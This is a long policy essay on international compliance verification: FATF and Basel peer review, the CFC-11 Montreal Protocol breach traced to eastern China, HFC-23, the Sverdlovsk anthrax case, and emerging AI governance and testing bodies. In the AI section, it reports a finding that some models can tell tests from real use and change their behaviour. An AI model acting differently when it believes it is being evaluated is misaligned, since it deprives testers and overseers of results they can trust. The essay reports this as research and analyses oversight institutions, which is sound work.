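Governments copy rules they cannot use even when nobody grades them. Many countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted parts of its capital standards, although the Committee never reviews those countries. Emily Jones and colleagues, in *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), found that some governments did so to impress investors or keep up with neighbours, and that some never enforced the rules they adopted. Sharman described much the same motives. The consequences of failure differ, however, because a country that falls short of the Basel rules does not appear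 on a list that banks consult.

### Rules written by a club

Defenders of the FATF's reach can argue that it rests on consent. Each member of a regional body has promised to apply the Recommendations, and in 2005 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1617, strongly urged all countries to do so. Non-members also take part in the FATF's work. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of the FATF's 2024–25 report, 146 jurisdictions attended its plenaries in person that year, and 177 projects involved the regional bodies or their members. Kenya, Senegal and the Cayman Islands have had guest seats.

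Consent means less when a country that refuses the FATF's standards can still be listed, and banks will respond to the listing whether or not the country agreed to them. The chair of a regional body can speak for its members at the FATF, but the FATF's own members make the decisions. Those members have also been slow to follow some of their own rules, as the United States was on company ownership, while small financial centres changed their laws under threat.

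Giving every country a vote would answer the complaint but make agreement harder. The FATF decides by consensus, so each new member could block a decision. In the IPCC, where 195 governments have equal standing, a minority has held up the timetable for three years. The FATF's 40 members can agree on difficult rules partly because most of the countries that have to follow them take no part in the decision.

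The better defence of applying the FATF's rules to non-members is that money laundering harms people in other countries. Nauru's shell banks took in money from Russia, and few Nauruans would have voted to close them for the Russians' sake. That justifies telling a state to stop selling anonymity to foreigners, whether or not it helped to write the rule. It is a much weaker reason to require a country with a handful of banks to have its own risk assessment, statistics and specialist prosecutors, as a financial centre would. In December 2025 the FATF was collecting examples of good practice from low-capacity countries, and its plan for tailored assessments could allow it to ask first for the controls that protect other countries, and for the rest once the country has people to run them.

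## What happens when a treaty relies on self-reporting and outsiders find the breach?

Reviewers from the FATF and the Basel Committee read a member's laws and question its officials, but the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relies mainly on self-reporting. Governments declare what they have produced and traded, and no international inspector visits to check. In 2018 American scientists used air samples to show that someone was probably making large amounts of CFC-11, a banned chemical, without any government declaring it.

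### What governments report

All 198 parties to the treaty (197 states and the European Union) send yearly figures on each controlled chemical to the Ozone Secretariat, which belongs to the UN Environment Programme in Nairobi. They report how much they produced, imported, exported and destroyed, and how much they used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The secretariat then works out two totals and compares them with the country's limits:

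controlled production = production − amount destroyed − feedstock

consumption = controlled production + imports − exports

The secretariat has about 20 staff and costs a little over $5 million a year. It chases late figures, asks governments to explain odd ones and organises the parties' meetings. If a country exceeds a limit, the case goes to a committee of ten parties, which normally negotiates a plan to bring the country back under it. The parties can also suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, but they prefer to help it comply. Richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals.

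Parties may also report illegal trade that they have proved. The Ozone Secretariat's list of these cases includes 2.7 tonnes of a refrigerant bound for Iraq that an exporter tried to hide from Chinese customs in 2023. A case reaches the list only if a government catches the offender and chooses to tell the other parties.

The Multilateral Fund paid for some factory checks. It promised China $150 million to close its CFC plants. The World Bank verified that the known plants had stopped production, but its checks could not detect undeclared plants.

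### From a concentration to an emission

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. World production peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. Rich countries stopped first, and the rest had to stop by 2010. The gas still leaks from old buildings and refrigerators, so its presence in the air does not prove a breach. Scientists had to work out whether more was escaping than old foam could release.

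The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has measured CFC-11 for decades. About once a week, staff and partner institutions fill pairs of flasks with clean air at 12 remote sites, including the South Pole and Hawaii, and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. The average of these readings shows how much CFC-11 the atmosphere holds, because the gas lasts for about 50 years and spreads around the world. One part per trillion (ppt) in the air equals about 24,000 tonnes of the gas.

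Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a nearly constant share of the gas each year. If the amount in the air falls by less than sunlight destroys, new emissions must have made up the difference:

emissions = amount in the air ÷ lifetime − yearly fall in the amount in the air

The table applies this to rounded concentrations, using the 57.5-year lifetime from the main estimate in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018).

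| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration, ppt | 247 | 230 |
| Amount in the air, thousand tonnes | 5,930 | 5,520 |
| Destroyed each year, thousand tonnes | 103 | 96 |
| Yearly fall in concentration, ppt | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Yearly fall in the amount in the air, thousand tonnes | 50 | 24 |
| Emissions each year, thousand tonnes | 53 | 72 |

This simple version treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Montzka and colleagues used three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, with air moving between them at realistic speeds. They estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016. The second figure is lower than the one in the table partly because their period begins earlier, before the decline had slowed so much. They put the increase at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.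 The range is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a two in three chance that it contains the true value.

The lifetime of the gas is uncertain, with a likely range of 43 to 67 years. An error in the lifetime would shift the estimates for both periods by almost the same amount, so this uncertainty adds only about 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty of the increase.

Changes in the weather matter more. The stratosphere contains less CFC-11 than the air below, so a change in how the two mix can slow the decline at ground level without new emissions. Detailed climate simulations of this effect showed that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the researchers' estimate. But models with constant emissions couldn't reproduce the measurements. The gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north,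 where most industry is. After 2012, polluted air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to carry extra CFC-11 along with industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

Old foam was the obvious alternative explanation. NOAA (2018) calculated in its fact sheet on the paper that, for this to be the cause, the yearly leakage rate from all existing stocks would have had to double in ten years, from 3.5% to 7%. Demolition could release more CFC-11, but mostly in the rich countries that had used it first, and American emissions had fallen. The researchers concluded by elimination that unreported production was the most likely cause, but they could not identify the country responsible from the flask samples.

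The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 should have become 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002 as old foam leaked less of the gas, but the rate stayed the same for a decade. Either some unreported production began well before 2012, or scientists had misjudged how much CFC-11 was left in foam and how quickly it escaped.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring global emissions because they avoid local pollution, but scientists need closer stations to find a source. South Korea has one at Gosan, on the island of Jeju, and Japan has one on the southern island of Hateruma. Their instruments take readings many times a day, and the concentration jumps when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland.

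Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather models to calculate where the air had been in the days before each reading. They then worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the jumps in CFC-11. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and the surrounding area.

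The increase traced to China was 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. The source of the rest is unknown. Rigby said in Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* that signals at stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions in their regions. But the two Asian stations receive little air from western China, and large parts of the world have no suitable station.

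### What investigators found in the foam industry

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in London and Washington, had meanwhile started asking foam makers directly whether they used CFC-11. Of the 21 it surveyed in ten Chinese provinces, 18 confirmed that they did, according to EIA's statement to the treaty's parties in July 2018. Traders said that most of the industry used it because it was cheaper and made better foam. Some companies produced the gas themselves, and others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reports that laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies in the survey.

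EIA calculated in *Blowing It* (2018) that use on the scale these companies described could explain most of the emissions in the atmospheric study. These accounts are weaker evidence than the samples, because EIA did not choose the firms at random and a trader who says that everybody breaks the law may be trying to reassure a customer.

China's government confirmed part of the story within weeks and stepped up its checks. The table comes from the Chinese embassy's first account, as described in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, and from China's report to the other parties, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019).

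| Campaign | Firms inspected | Firms whose products inspectors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | 19 | Not stated | CFC-11 at one firm; six still under investigation |
| August–October 2018 | 1,172 | 394 | Six firms fined |
| June–August 2019 | 656 | 322 | Samples from 37 firms sent for laboratory tests |

The government caught six firms out of 394, a much smaller share than EIA's 18 out of 21. The government had wider access than EIA, but by August 2018 every foam maker in China had reason to hide its stock or stop using it. The six fines totaled 1.4 million yuan, or about $34,000 a firm. EIA had already complained that penalties were too low to deter anyone, and in 2019 the ministry began revising the regulation to raise them.

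The environment ministry also discovered three illegal CFC-11 plants in 2018 and 2019, one of them behind a seafood processing workshop in Liaoning province. Officials found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at two of the three. Eastern China's extra emissions were 7,000 tonnes a year, so either these plants had already sold far more than officials found, or most producers closed without being caught.

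China then turned to carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, which 16 Chinese plants produced as a by-product of making other chemicals. From June 2019 the environment ministry kept teams at all 16, in two-week shifts, to track the chemical through storage and sale. It also required online meters. The teams served as a small national inspectorate, with a right of entry that no international body had.

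### How far emissions fell

A second study led by Montzka, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), found that the worldwide decline in CFC-11 had sped up again. According to NOAA (2021), emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. A companion study of the Korean and Japanese readings, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012.

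Publicity and enforcement probably both helped, but illegal production may already have been shrinking when the first study appeared in May 2018. According to the companion study, emissions of carbon tetrachloride in eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. Foam makers may have spent the months after May 2018 using up their stocks. Nobody outside China knows enough about the trade to say why production would have shrunk.

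CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. According to CIRES, Montzka called it "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" that the treaty appeared to have passed. The parties never formally found China in breach, though the treaty limits all production in a country, including illegal production. China's ministry disputed the 2019 study but promised tougher penalties and a monitoring network, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. China could fix the problem without admitting its size, which may have made cooperation easier.

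Much of the illegal gas has not yet escaped. EIA (2021) cites an estimate from the second Montzka study that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes went into foam. The treaty controls production and consumption but not leaks from existing products, so the gas will reach the air over the coming decades unless someone collects and destroys the foam.

### HFC-23, where exposure has achieved less

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. It does not damage the ozone layer, but a tonne of it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it before it escapes. China and India, which made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, started ambitious programmes in 2015 to cut HFC-23 emissions.

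If the programmes to cut HFC-23 had worked as reported, global emissions of the gas would have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020). Their measurements showed a record 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018. The gap between expected and measured emissions for 2015 to 2017 was equivalent to about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Stanley and colleagues suggested that either the reported cuts had not fully happened or factories were making unreported HCFC-22.

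Even if a government's figures were wrong, no party had broken the treaty. The industry paper *Trends in HFC-23 By-product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production* points out that the duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" comes from the Kigali Amendment of 2016 and began only on 1 January 2020. China and India ratified the amendment in 2021.

The duty has not yet closed the gap between declared and measured emissions. Ben Adam and colleagues reported in 2024 that global HFC-23 emissions fell from about 17,000 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, a much smaller drop than the declared destruction implied. Dominique Rust and colleagues tested whether the destruction technology might be to blame. They released a known quantity of a harmless tracer gas beside a Dutch factory and measured it downwind together with HFC-23, which let them calculate the factory's HFC-23 emissions. These were small,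 so the equipment works when operators run it properly.

Police could raid anyone who made CFC-11 because it was banned, but HFC-23 comes from legal factories, so regulators have to show that each factory could practicably have burned more of the gas. The treaty also leaves out many related emissions. The campaign group EIA (2023) estimates that leaks of feedstocks, by-products and intermediates from fluorochemical plants are equivalent to as much as 492 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

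### Sverdlovsk and a treaty without a shared record

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Almost 190 states have joined. The treaty has no inspectors and does not itself require members to file any figures. Since 1987 members have promised to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but only about half do so, and many declarations are not public. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

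The convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when members created an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. The unit began with three people, and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The staff organise meetings, collect the declarations and help countries write laws, but they have no mandate to judge whether a declaration is true.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. The authorities blamed infected meat, and this was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter in March 1980, but could not prove its case. When Soviet doctors presented the Soviet explanation in America in 1988, many scientists accepted it, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against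 biological weapons.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had evidence to the contrary. They had done the autopsies and had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, which confiscated the hospital records. In 42 cases they found damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, which is typical of inhaled anthrax, not of anthrax from infected food. They could not publish this until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

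In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson was allowed to bring a team to the city that year and again in 1993. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed victims' families to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on 2 April. The team published its map in *Science* in 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the deaths.

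For most of those fifteen years, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Western governments learned its scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989.

### What outsiders need to catch a breach

Scientists in Colorado could study Chinese emissions because CFC-11 crosses borders and has no natural source. The Sverdlovsk spores were harder to study from abroad because they fell inside the Soviet Union and caused a disease that local animals already had. Many kinds of misconduct leave even less for a foreigner to measure, and air samples cannot reveal laundered money, a false bank balance or an AI model in training.

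The people who collect the evidence also have to be free to publish it. Abramova and Grinberg had good evidence in 1979, but they lived under the government that it incriminated. China, by contrast, could neither close the stations in South Korea and Japan nor edit their readings. Having more than one network also helped. Between 2008 and 2012, NOAA's measurements of the decline in CFC-11 differed by 0.2 ppt a year from those of the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, an international research network. That was a noticeable error when the slowdown that mattered was about 1 ppt a year. NOAA corrected its calibration in 2016, and the disagreement almost disappeared.

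The figures that governments reported to the Ozone Secretariat were also useful, even though they turned out to be incomplete. Declared production was close to zero, so emissions of 67,000 tonnes showed that someone had not declared everything. Outsiders have little to compare under the biological weapons treaty. A state that secretly makes weapons will leave them out of its declaration, and outside scientists have no independent total to check it against.

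Someone must also be able and willing to act on a finding. The Montreal Protocol's parties, including China, met two months after the CFC-11 paper appeared. Legal substitutes existed, so China's foam makers gained little by using CFC-11, and the government had no strategic reason to protect them. A state with a secret weapons programme has a strong reason to deny it. Under the biological weapons treaty, members can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. Russia, the only state to have tried this, accused the United States in 2022 of running military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the proposal failed.

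### Who pays for the instruments

The Ozone Secretariat's budget covers none of the measurements that exposed the CFC-11 breach. The US government paid for most of the first discovery through NOAA, and the National Science Foundation supported sampling in Greenland and at the South Pole. Institutions in Australia, Canada, Ireland and Israel helped collect flasks. NASA and agencies in several other countries support the second network. Analysing the data took 17 researchers, but that was a small effort compared with collecting weekly samples for more than two decades, which NOAA had done mostly for other reasons.

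The system therefore costs the treaty little but depends on a few rich governments, much as the IPCC does. In 2025 the White House proposed ending the funding for NOAA's climate laboratories, including the one that runs the flask network. Missed samples can't be collected later, so a gap of a few years would leave researchers unable to tell when a new source had appeared.

The network also has geographic gaps. Stations that can trace emissions to a region mainly cover eastern Asia, western Europe, North America and Australia, with little coverage of Africa, South America, India, the Middle East or Russia. If the illegal producers had been in one of the poorly covered regions, scientists would still have noticed the worldwide increase, but they might not have found the country. Rigby's team described these gaps in The Conversation (2019).

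The parties have since begun looking for places to add stations, and the European Union has paid for a pilot project. China told the other parties that it would start building its own stations in 2021 and measuring in 2022. These could locate a source within China much more precisely than a station on a Korean island can. But China would be running the stations that test its own compliance, so they will be useful to other countries only if it publishes the readings.

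## Which AI bodies already work this way?

Governments that want to know what an AI model can do depend on published research, company disclosures and tests that companies allow. Several international bodies now gather this evidence, and most borrow their experts, as the IPCC and the FATF do. Only the OECD began working on AI before 2023, and none of these bodies seems to publish a budget for its AI work.

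### Two scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. According to DSIT, the British science ministry, Britain commissioned the report and put its secretariat in the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The first full edition, published in January 2025, credited about ten people as its secretariat, some of them from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Mila's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the report.

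The International AI Safety Report (2026), the second edition, came out on 3 February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The report found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so institutes that test models can rely less on a good result than they used to.

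The UN General Assembly created the second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members, including Bengio, serve in a personal capacity. UN staff support the panel, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide that support from existing resources.

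The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and has since begun publishing short briefs on particular themes, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The panel has to present its findings at every Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that the Assembly set up at the same time as the panel.

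The first Dialogue was a two-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, which the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes as a guide to where governments agree. Governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, also have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities in time for a UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

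| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first report | Under two years (1988–1990) | Six months for an interim report, 15 for a full one | Five months from appointment to a preliminary report |
| Interval between reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year |
| Experts | 664 in the current cycle | More than 100 | 40 |
| Who chooses them | A bureau of scientists, mostly from government nominations | The chair and his team; governments nominate only the advisers | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
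| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers | The panel |

Dropping government approval saves less time than the table suggests, because an IPCC approval session lasts only about a week. The AI reports are quick mainly because they are shorter, have fewer authors and go through lighter review. The IPCC was also quick when it was new. Governments slow the IPCC more by controlling the outline and timetable than through the approval session, whereas Bengio's team could finish in time for the next AI summit.

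An annual report suits a field in which companies replace their leading models within months. But a government that has not approved a text can ignore it more easily. The United States backed the first edition of the Safety Report and declined to back the second. It also left the IPCC, even though governments do approve that panel's texts.

The two AI panels face different kinds of pressure. Governments vote to appoint the UN panel's members, which gives the panel worldwide standing but also lets governments object to the whole list. The Safety Report depends on one government, Britain, for its secretariat, which sits inside an institute whose test results are part of the report's evidence. Britain has so far left the content to the writers. The arrangement resembles the FSB's dependence on the BIS, except that the BIS doesn't supply the research that the FSB assesses.

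### The OECD and the Shanghai organisation

The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover areas such as transparency and safety, and governments that sign up promise to follow them but face no penalty if they don't. Since 2024 the OECD has also housed the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France launched as a separate body in 2020. Permanent staff in Paris draft documents with help from outside experts, and national officials make the decisions. Member governments fund the work through dues and voluntary contributions, but the OECD's general budget does not show how much goes to AI.

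The OECD's closest equivalent to monitoring companies is a questionnaire. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, and in 2025 the OECD began publishing developers' own accounts of how they follow it. About 20 organisations answered in the first round. Developers report on themselves, as countries do under the Montreal Protocol, but the OECD has no equivalent of atmospheric measurements to check the reports against. Outsiders can learn from the answers which companies claim to do a particular kind of test, but little more.

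China's new body has a firmer legal basis and a much shorter record. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays reporting by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

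Under the agreement, WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, mentions no tests, reviews or standards in its accounts. The most concrete promise at the launch came from China's government, which offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. That is closer to the technical assistance that the FATF's regional bodies arrange than to oversight. WAICO has not announced how many staff it will have or how members will share the costs.

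Guterres attended the signing, although WAICO is outside the UN system. He told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many of the 29 founders have no institute that tests AI models, so they may need training most, though they will not learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

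### A network of testers

The body most like the Basel Committee is a group of national AI institutes. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor any of the WAICO founders named above is a member.

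The network has not publicly described a separate secretariat. Britain became its coordinator when the network changed its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members send their own staff to meetings, which they hold alongside large AI research conferences, in San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026. This saves travel because many of the people they need are already there.

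Members have also tested models together. In one exercise, they translated questions into ten languages and tested Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2 to see how well safety tests carry over from one language to another. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the institutes' account of the exercise, lists 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 agent tasks, in which a model had to carry out several steps by itself. Both models were open-weight, meaning that their developers had published the files needed to run them, so the institutes didn't need a company's permission. They would have needed it to run the same exercise on an unreleased model.

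The purpose was to improve the methods, not to grade either model's safety. A useful next step would be to copy the Basel Committee's test on identical portfolios, with each institute testing the same model for the same danger without seeing the others' answers. The spread in their answers would show how much a finding depends on who does the testing.

The network published its first guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside firms and organisations that test models, and explains how to choose an existing set of questions, run it and check the automatic grading. It advises testers to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample. It also warns that an unsuitable prompt can make a model do badly, so testers must try to bring out its best performance before concluding that it cannot do something.

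The guidance leaves out the tests that bear most directly on severe risks:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards, known as red-teaming
- tests of agents that use tools over long tasks
- studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful that they could not do with an internet search
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do

The network's guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. The network refers readers to other organisations' documents for some of the subjects it omits and may take them up later. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a particular priority for the next documents. After almost two years, the ten members have agreed on the easier part of the work. The guidance is advisory, and members do not review each other's institutes against it.

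Secrecy will make such reviews harder than they are in banking. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test but withholding the questions on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Published questions could help attackers, and developers could train models on them. Institutes that want to check each other's most important results would have to share those questions privately.

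### What the national institutes can contribute

A network body can do only what its members' staff and access allow, and the members' resources are very unequal. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models from the world's leading developers. It has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million of this, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The total is less than the FATF's budget.

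Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, puts the British institute's funding at nearly $90 million a year, almost six times as much, and its staff at more than three times as many. The institute, AISI, has more than 100 technical staff. A minister told Parliament that it had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The other members spend much less. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, which per year is about half of CAISI's funding. Australia announced A$29.9 million for a new institute in 2025. Japan's institute had about 30 staff that year, and the government planned to expand it to around 200. France coordinates experts from existing public bodies through its institute, INESIA, instead of creating a new agency. Kenya is a member but has no testing institute on a comparable scale. If the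 network shared out a demanding test programme, Britain would have to do much of it.

Besides having limited money, CAISI has no duties set out in law, and neither companies nor other federal agencies have to follow its advice. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The House science committee has backed a bill that would write CAISI's role into law and allow it $20 million a year. An earlier draft bill proposed $100 million.

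Transformer also points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the AISI finds more, but CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish. Like CAISI, the AISI has no legal power over developers. Its advantages are money, staff and close links with the rest of the British government, including the cybersecurity agency.

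### When Washington blocked early access

The British institute's most valuable asset is early access to new models, which companies voluntarily let it test before release. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, an American request interrupted that access.

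Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* notes that this was the first time the AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

On 24 September the news site Politico reported that the reason was a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic not share new models with the AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.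 A British official confirmed the report the next day (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

The official explanation is plausible, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software could expose American networks before anyone had fixed the flaws. It also fits with the AISI testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release that same month, if US officials had finished reviewing it first. But the official also called the review "our policy with every new frontier model", and the AISI had not lost access to earlier Anthropic models, so the policy was either newer than he suggested or applied more strictly than before.

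The block is known to have prevented only one pre-release test, that of Mythos 5.1. It may also have affected three models released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but neither company confirmed this. The AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But because CAISI was barred from publishing, the public could not expect an assessment of Mythos 5.1 from either government's testers before its release.

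The White House reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that the news came from the Telegraph on 11 October, and that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented when Reuters asked. Nobody has published the date the request took effect. The reported reversal came 17 days after the request was first in the news and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

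This was a short interruption between close allies that both belong to the network and have a memorandum on sharing research and tests. Neither the network nor the memorandum gave the AISI a right of access to any model. American universities could still nominate scientists to the IPCC after the United States left it, but no university can lend a foreign tester a company's unreleased model. American developers are now free to share their models with the AISI again, but they have no duty to do so, and Washington could repeat its request without breaking a treaty.

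## Can regulators work as peers when their governments are rivals?

In 2026 the White House kept new American AI models from British testers for several weeks, although the two governments are close allies. China and the United States are rivals, yet their bank supervisors have sat on the same committee since 2009 and agreed on capital rules. Scholars disagree about what makes such cooperation between rivals possible.

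### Shared training or shared interests?

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that bank supervisors, competition authorities and judges contact their counterparts abroad directly, so states do not deal with each other only through foreign ministries. These officials have similar training and problems, and they expect to need each other again. A supervisor who hides a failing bank from foreign colleagues will get less help next time.

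Kal Raustiala explained how networks of regulators spread rules in a 2002 article in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*. Agencies in smaller countries copy the methods of a powerful regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers them training and information. Each agency that adopts a method makes it more useful to the others, just as each new subscriber does for a telephone network.

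The political scientist Daniel Drezner challenged this view in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He argued that regulators can settle the details only when the governments of the largest economies already want roughly the same thing. Each government, he argued, wants the rule that requires the least change from its own firms and voters. In his account, the result depends on whether the great powers agree with each other and whether other states agree with them.

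| | Other states agree with the great powers | Other states disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonised standards, which nearly everybody applies | Club standards, which the powers write in a small body and press on the rest |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards, for which each power recruits followers | Sham standards, which many governments sign and few enforce |

Drezner treated the rules against money laundering as club standards, and the rules on genetically modified food, over which the United States and the EU disagreed, as rival standards. If Slaughter and Raustiala are right, officials should be able to keep working together even when relations between their governments become quite hostile, whereas Drezner's theory implies that their cooperation depends on whether the governments still want the same rules. He counted only the United States and the EU as great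 powers, so China's entry into the financial bodies is a useful test.

### China in the financial bodies

China joined the FATF in 2007. In 2009 the Basel Committee and the new FSB admitted it along with other large emerging economies.

China adopted the Basel rules faster than some of the countries that had written them. Its 2012 regulation required banks to hold top-quality capital equal to at least 5% of their risk-weighted assets, above the Basel III minimum of 4.5%. In September 2013 the Committee's reviewers graded China's capital rules compliant, the highest of four grades. They found 12 of the 14 parts compliant and the other two largely compliant. A year later the EU received the third-highest grade. China has applied its version of the final Basel III rules since January 2024, a year before the EU and well ahead of the United States.

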